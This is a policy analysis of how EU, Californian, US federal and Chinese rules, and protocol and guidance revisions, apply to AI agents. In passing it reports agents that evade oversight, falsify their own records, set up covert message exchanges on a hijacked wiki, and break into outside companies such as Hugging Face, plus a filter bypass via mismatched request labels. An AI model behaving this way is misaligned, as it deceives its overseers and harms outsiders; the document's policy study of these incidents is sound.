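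Data protection law already applies to both agents, because invoices and job applications contain personal data. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority holds the organisation deploying an agent responsible for how the agent handles personal data, and wants strict limits on how long an agent's memory keeps that data. The guidance, which sets out how the authority interprets binding law, also adopts a version of the Rule of Two, a security checklist that Meta had published within the previous four months.

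### Human oversight of a hiring agent

The Act requires that people be able to understand, monitor and interrupt a high-risk system, to an extent that suits its risks and autonomy. Nannini and colleagues think this is particularly difficult with agents, because a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or from training that rewarded evasion. They wrote this three months before OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records.

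They conclude that ordinary software, not instructions to the model, must enforce the limits on a high-risk agent. If courts and regulators agree, least privilege will become a legal duty for these agents.

Oversight also has to come at the right time, because a company can't recall a rejection letter and checking the hiring agent's decisions afterwards may be too late. The law requires approval beforehand only if the remaining risk to applicants would be unacceptable without it. To keep approval from delaying everything, Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review. If a recruiter questions one rejection, the agent could continue arranging interviews for candidates whose places don't depend on her decision.

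None of this ensures that the recruiter will read what she approves. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that the person overseeing an AI system can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. A recruiter who had to confirm 300 rankings in an afternoon would be in this position. Nannini and colleagues argue that the developer must be able to show that oversight worked in practice, which would require records of who decided what and why. Such records would at least show if she had approved the rankings too quickly to have read them.

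### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This test is workable for ordinary software, which changes when somebody installs an update, but an agent can change without one.

The hiring agent can choose among tools on a documented list, or look up the company's current vacancies, without a new assessment if the developer tested and recorded this behaviour beforehand. It may well need a new assessment if it keeps retraining its model on recruiters' decisions and the original assessment didn't cover this.

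Gradual drift is the hardest case. Suppose the hiring agent stores notes on past hires and gradually comes to favour applicants from one college. Nobody has changed the model or the scaffold, and the modification has no single date. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular copies of the agent's memory, tools and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the results of the original assessment. The developer could, for example, run the same 200 test applications every month and investigate any shift in the rankings beyond a set limit.

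They conclude that companies can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. In April they described this as current law, but the amendment has postponed the relevant requirements for hiring agents until December 2027. The conclusion is still a useful warning for developers, though no court has yet tested this interpretation. It could also be too strict, because nobody can trace every change in a complex agent's behaviour, and a regulator may accept monitoring that catches the important ones.

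### Duties split among several companies

The model's developer, the agent's vendor and the company using the agent have separate duties. The vendor must obtain the model's documentation and take the model's known limitations into account. Adapting the model slightly doesn't make the vendor its legal provider. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold at an adaptation that uses one third of the computing power used for the original training, which few vendors will approach.

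A customer can more easily take on the vendor's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, if the furniture maker bought a kit for building office agents and its personnel manager used it to rank job applicants, the company would become the legal provider of a high-risk system, probably without knowing it.

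The sellers of such kits, by contrast, can't predict what customers will build. Nannini and colleagues advise them either to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can reasonably foresee. A contract alone would protect the vendor more than it would protect job applicants. Software that detected a folder of CVs and warned the manager would protect both better.

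A separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, determines who pays for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Nannini and colleagues consider a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements strong evidence of a defect.

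The directive would not, however, help the furniture maker recover €4,180 from its vendor. It lets individuals claim for injury and for damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses. "AI Agents Under EU Law" includes the example of an investor who loses money on an agent's bad advice, which is doubtful because that loss is also purely financial. The furniture maker would have to rely on its contract or on national law, so it should negotiate who bears such a loss before it connects the agent to its bank.

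### What companies must report

Under the AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case that shows how much these rules miss. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report.

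The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. The US agencies' category of "control incident" fits such a case better because it doesn't require harm to outsiders. A developer can report only incidents it has noticed, and the duty to report begins only once a model is on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

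A separate duty to report incidents applies to high-risk systems, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The amended *Article 113*, which sets when the Act's rules apply, doesn't postpone this duty. But it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has no practical effect yet.

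California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unlike the EU's reporting duty, California's isn't limited to models on the market.

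The definition is narrow in other ways. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's falsified records might qualify, since ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, but the company could dispute what "materially" means. California will need a broader definition if it wants to learn of near-misses.

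### Whether EU law reaches laboratory tests

The summer's incidents gave the EU its first serious chance to enforce the model rules. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

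OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, and both later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, as summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

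The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could counter that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The exemption seems a weaker defence for the small share of agents in the Hugging Face attack that ran on a publicly available model. It also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test anything outside its sandbox. If the lawyers are right, the Act regulates the public version of a model, which has safeguards, more closely than the unreleased version without them, even though the unreleased version is more dangerous to outsiders.

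### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances (harms to rights that a whole community shares). The case therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI law covers tests.

In part of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and ignored warning signs, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July, after staff had found agents using a message board, will probably be important to these allegations.

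The other part concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true, the gap would be strong evidence that the public can't judge the problem from voluntary disclosures. It wouldn't necessarily prove deception, since some incidents may have been trivial and OpenAI may have counted differently for investigators and for the public.

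OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a fair point about consistency, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies, but this doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

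California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much larger if it counted one for each customer OpenAI misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more than the penalties.

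The deception claim could discourage companies from publishing detailed safety promises, because prosecutors can compare those promises with the company's conduct. A company that publishes nothing is safer from this kind of claim. California partly avoids the problem through SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

### US federal and Chinese measures

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is much lighter. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The order expressly rules out its use to create any mandatory licence or pre-clearance for AI models.

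It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would cover a criminal who tells an agent to attack a bank, but it is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody told those agents to attack and the main US hacking law requires intentional access. An earlier order from December 2025 aimed to protect AI companies from differing state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 can stay in force and California's lawsuit can proceed unless Congress or a court stops them.

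China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They would cover a shopping agent for consumers, but not an invoice agent that a factory used only internally. China plans standards for agent identity, and its internet regulator has called for a central register. Both would be more specific to agents than the 2023 rules. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve agents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). These would limit which technologies companies can take abroad, but wouldn't set safety requirements for agents used in China.

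### Should the rules be binding?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed detailed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants leading laboratories to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

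The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones put the companies that follow them at a disadvantage. A laboratory that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law can require the same testing of every company it covers. When disclosure was voluntary, developers disclosed no safety results for most of the agents in the AI Agent Index, and if California's allegation about OpenAI is true, even companies that do disclose may leave much out.

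Customers and courts are poorly placed to discipline careless companies when the victim is a stranger to the developer, as Hugging Face was, or can't tell whose agent did the damage. This weakens opponents' argument that such discipline makes new rules unnecessary. Insurers could fill some of the gap by charging risky developers higher premiums, but Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are excluding AI from their policies and specialists cover only narrow risks.

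A better objection is that the practices are too immature to write into law. A 2024 law requiring human approval of every action would have imposed a safeguard that fails once people stop reading the requests. The AI Act also supports this objection. Its test for a substantial modification suits software updates better than agents whose behaviour drifts, and the EU had to postpone the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready.

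Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring a result and leaving the method to guidance that is easier to revise. For example, a law could require that a hijacked payment agent be unable to send money to an unverified account, without specifying CaMeL, an allowlist or human approval. The disadvantage is that such laws can be vague. Nannini and colleagues complain that requiring an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity gives engineers little direction. Incident reporting mostly avoids this difficulty, because a company can describe what its agent did even if nobody yet agrees on how to prevent it.

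Binding rules may also favour large companies. "AI Agents Under EU Law" proposes a twelve-step compliance programme and finds that at least ten other EU laws may apply alongside the AI Act. A ten-person company that sells hiring agents can't hire a compliance department as OpenAI can. The EU's systemic-risk duties and SB 53 both have thresholds that exempt small models, and so most small developers. Such thresholds help where the danger comes from very capable models. They help less with high-risk uses, because a biased hiring agent harms applicants whatever the size of its vendor. For those uses, free test sets and document templates from regulators would reduce the burden without reducing the protection.

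According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford outside testing better than a new competitor can, and a government that relied on the leading laboratories' expertise might adopt their methods as the standard. But Amodei's self-interest doesn't show that his proposals are wrong, and several of them would restrict Anthropic more than most of its competitors. For example, only a company close to the frontier would have to wait before using its strongest model to build the next one.

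Some proposals would protect incumbents more than others. Officials who could block training could also keep out newcomers, so their power would need published criteria and a right of appeal. A duty to report incidents would protect incumbents much less, because the companies that run the most agents would have the most to report.

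## How fast the guidance is revised

Singapore revised its guidance on agents after 118 days in 2026, and three US agencies responded to the attack on Hugging Face within 87 days. Formal standards take much longer. The European standards meant to tell companies how to comply with the AI Act were due in April 2025, and their absence was one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in July 2026.

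### The intervals

Most of the dates below come from the documents themselves. The 1 May date for the five countries' guidance comes from a CISA bulletin (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has since published Canada's own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). For comparison, the table includes NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces that guide's history back to 1991.

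| What changed | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's list to first government guide | OpenAI's white paper, December 2023 | Singapore's framework, 22 January 2026 | 25 months |
| Singapore's framework | Version 1.0, 22 January 2026 | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 | 118 days |
| Five-country guidance | Original, 1 May 2026 | Canadian edition, 21 July 2026 | 81 days |
| Canadian edition | 21 July 2026 | Last modified 10 September 2026 | 51 days |
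| US response to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Ten practices, version 1.0, 16 October 2026 | 87 days |
| Model Context Protocol | 25 November 2025 | 28 July 2026 | 245 days |
| Model Context Protocol, next version | 28 July 2026 | Planned for 30 March 2027 | 245 days |
| Claude Code's rule on asking permission | In force at the end of 2025 | Replaced as the default in August 2026 | At least 7 months |
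| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Amended July 2026 | 2 years |
| NIST's general incident guide | 2012 edition | 2025 edition | 13 years |

Most of the documents about agents have been revised only once, so these figures don't establish a regular pace. They do show how quickly a detailed rule could go out of date. The longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. If a government had set a limit based on the October figure, agents would have outgrown it in less time than Singapore took to revise its guidance.

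### What changed between versions

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, collected comments from companies after publishing the first version of its framework. The main changes it lists for version 1.5 are all additions, updates or refinements. IMDA added two factors to the risk assessment, the complexity of the system and the use of products from outside suppliers. It also added a discussion of risks that arise among several agents, advice to track how often and how quickly people overrule an agent, and 15 case studies.

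A company that had followed version 1.0 would therefore need to do more, but it would probably have to change little of what it had already done. IMDA updated the text again on 5 June without changing the version number, so a contract that cites "version 1.5" should also give the date.

Canada's edition differs from the original mostly in wording. It recommends adopting agents "cautiously" rather than "with security in mind". The original describes agents as relying on "an AI model, such as an LLM" (large language model), while the Canadian edition mentions only the LLM. Read literally, the Canadian wording excludes agents built on other kinds of model. The page has no list of changes, so readers can't tell what the September modification altered. It may have been a spelling correction. Both editions advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

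The Model Context Protocol, the common format for connecting models to tools, changed much more. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed sessions, in which an agent and a tool server opened a connection by exchanging messages and the server kept a record of it. Now each request carries the details the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. The furniture maker's purchase order tool could run on three machines without a shared record of connections. If the tool has to keep track of something between requests, it gives the agent a reference number to send back.

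Some of the features the maintainers removed were only one version old. In November 2025 they added a signal that told the agent when a user had finished a step elsewhere, such as logging in on a web page, and in July they deleted it. They also moved support for long-running tasks, an experimental feature of the November version, from the core protocol to an optional extension, and changed the method for collecting results. A developer who had already adopted both features had to rewrite that code to move to the new version.

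The revision improved security in some respects, such as by forbidding agents to use a credential from one login server with another. But SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which draws on a report by the security company Akamai, warns that the revision also created new weaknesses. An attacker might reach someone else's data by tampering with the information that the agent's side now holds between requests.

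Another of these weaknesses comes from a feature the maintainers present as an advantage. Requests now carry the tool's name in a label outside the message, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) explain in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that filters can read this label without opening the message. Akamai points out that the two may not match. A request labelled "look up order" could contain a payment, and a filter that checked only the label would let it through. The new version defines an error for mismatches, but this helps only if the server compares the label with the message. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but the risk follows from the design.

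In August 2026, Anthropic reversed a default in Claude Code on individual and team plans, so that a classifier handled most permission requests instead of the user. A customer whose security policy included the line "the agent asks before every command" would have had to correct the policy or change the setting.

### How each kind of document is made

These documents change at different speeds mainly because different numbers of people have to agree. Anthropic can change a default whenever it releases new software, without consulting anyone outside the company. This is useful if a safeguard has stopped working, but customers get no say, and Anthropic could reverse the change just as quickly.

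The Model Context Protocol has many more people to coordinate, including those who write proposals and those who maintain the software kits that developers build on. In November 2026 its maintainers adopted a fixed schedule with a release every six months, described in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026). Planning begins eight months before a release, and reviews of proposals begin six months before. A "soft freeze" begins two and a half months before the release, after which the maintainers accept only corrections and clarifications. Test versions of the main software kits come out a month later. In the last month, during the "hard freeze", the maintainers accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious faults, and each needs a vote of all the core maintainers.

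A proposal that isn't ready waits for the next release. If someone finds an attack just after the soft freeze and the fix needs a new feature, that feature will normally arrive eight and a half months later. The maintainers accept this delay so that everyone else can plan.

Government agencies can publish first and consult later, as Singapore did, or consult on a draft. NIST is consulting on a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), its classification of attacks on AI systems. According to NIST (2026), the draft followed an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and the agency's own research. NIST released it on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December, a period of 39 days. It must then consider the comments before issuing a final version.

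The draft focuses on attacks on agents and doesn't give deployers instructions. NIST wants it to supply common terms for later standards and practice guides. Defining terms first is slow, but it makes the later documents easier to compare. This matters because the US agencies describe a "control incident" in different ways.

The ten practices came out faster partly because NIST, NSA and CISA based them on two existing documents, NIST's general cybersecurity framework and the 2025 edition of its incident guide.

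NIST had also been considering what to add to that guide for AI. At the agency's workshop on 14 May, Nelson asked which incidents would justify new advice. He described AI as a target of attacks, a tool for deception, and something that strengthens attackers or defenders. None of these roles covers what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without acting on behalf of an attacker or a defender. If NIST had revised the guide in May, it might have needed to revise it again within months.

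Consensus standards take the longest. At ISO, the international standards organisation, experts appointed by national standards bodies work through several drafts. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on a near-final text. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Technical changes after that normally require a second, eight-week vote. ISO allows up to three years for a typical project and reviews each published standard at least every five years.

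This procedure lets small countries and competing companies object before a rule spreads. Buyers and sellers in different countries are more likely to accept the resulting standard than a text written by one company. However, a standard begun in December 2023, when OpenAI published its white paper, could have taken until December 2026 and still been within ISO's usual limit.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. After the bodies approve a standard, the Commission must still assess it and publish a reference to it before companies that follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. The request came seven months before OpenAI's white paper, so the people writing the standards had to deal with agents while the advice on agents was still being developed.

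If the EU had not postponed the legal requirements, the vendor of a hiring agent would have had to meet them without the standards meant to explain them. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection the requirements provide.

### Frequent revision against stable rules

An auditor needs a fixed text to check a product against. Suppose the furniture maker hires an auditor in April to check its invoice agent against Singapore's framework. By the time the report arrives in June, the framework has new advice on reviewing changes to agents. The report is still accurate for version 1.0, but the furniture maker can't use it to assure customers that the agent follows the current guidance.

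Constant changes can also make products less safe. A small vendor that spends a month adapting its payment tool to a new protocol has less time to test what the tool does with a malicious invoice. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits, so even a small incompatible change creates work for many developers.

Until July, incompatible changes to the protocol "could arrive without warning", according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts it. The July release introduced a policy of giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This gives vendors time to adapt, but it can also keep an old feature's weaknesses in use. An exception for urgent security problems is therefore sensible, and the maintainers have one for changes during the final month before a release.

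Rules that stay the same for too long carry a different risk, that a company follows them and wrongly believes it is safe. Advice focused on outside attackers would have done little to prepare a laboratory for agents that set up their own message board. If the US agencies had waited three years for a consensus standard, laboratories would have kept testing agents without common advice on such incidents.

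For voluntary guidance, frequent revision seems better as long as each version has a date, a list of changes and an archived copy of the one before. Readers can then decide whether a change affects them. IMDA's list makes this fairly easy, while a reader of the Canadian edition would have to compare the texts line by line. Laws and certification requirements should change less often and give companies time to adapt, because a company can be fined or lose a contract for failing to comply.

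### Do principles last longer than controls?

One way to combine the two is to keep the principles fixed and revise the specific controls. The record since 2023 gives this some support, since practices from OpenAI's white paper, such as testing, monitoring and shutdown, reappear in the government guidance of 2026. Least privilege is older than the white paper, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to apply "proven principles" from cybersecurity to agents.

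The specific methods changed sooner. A classifier replaced Claude Code's rule on asking permission, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol dropped a signal after 245 days. They are also replacing one of the protocol's methods for registering an agent's software on a login server, though that software still needs to be identified. The US agencies likewise expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out the ten practices.

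But principles may last partly because they are vague. "Human oversight" could describe a person who approves every action or one who only watches for trouble, so the principle stayed the same while the practice changed. A principle can also be sound but incomplete. Isolation was already good advice before July 2026, but the detail about checking every service that agents share would have helped OpenAI most.

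Guidance that states a required result can be more precise than a principle and still stay valid longer than guidance that specifies a particular control. For example, the furniture maker's contract with its vendor could say that the agent must never pay an account that isn't on the verified list. That requirement would still apply if the vendor changed the model or the protocol. A dated annex could list the current versions and the tests the agent has passed, and the vendor could update it after each protocol release in March and September.

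Someone would have to repeat the tests after every important change, including any between those dates. The company would also have to review the required results periodically, since a rule about verified accounts doesn't prevent duplicate payments.
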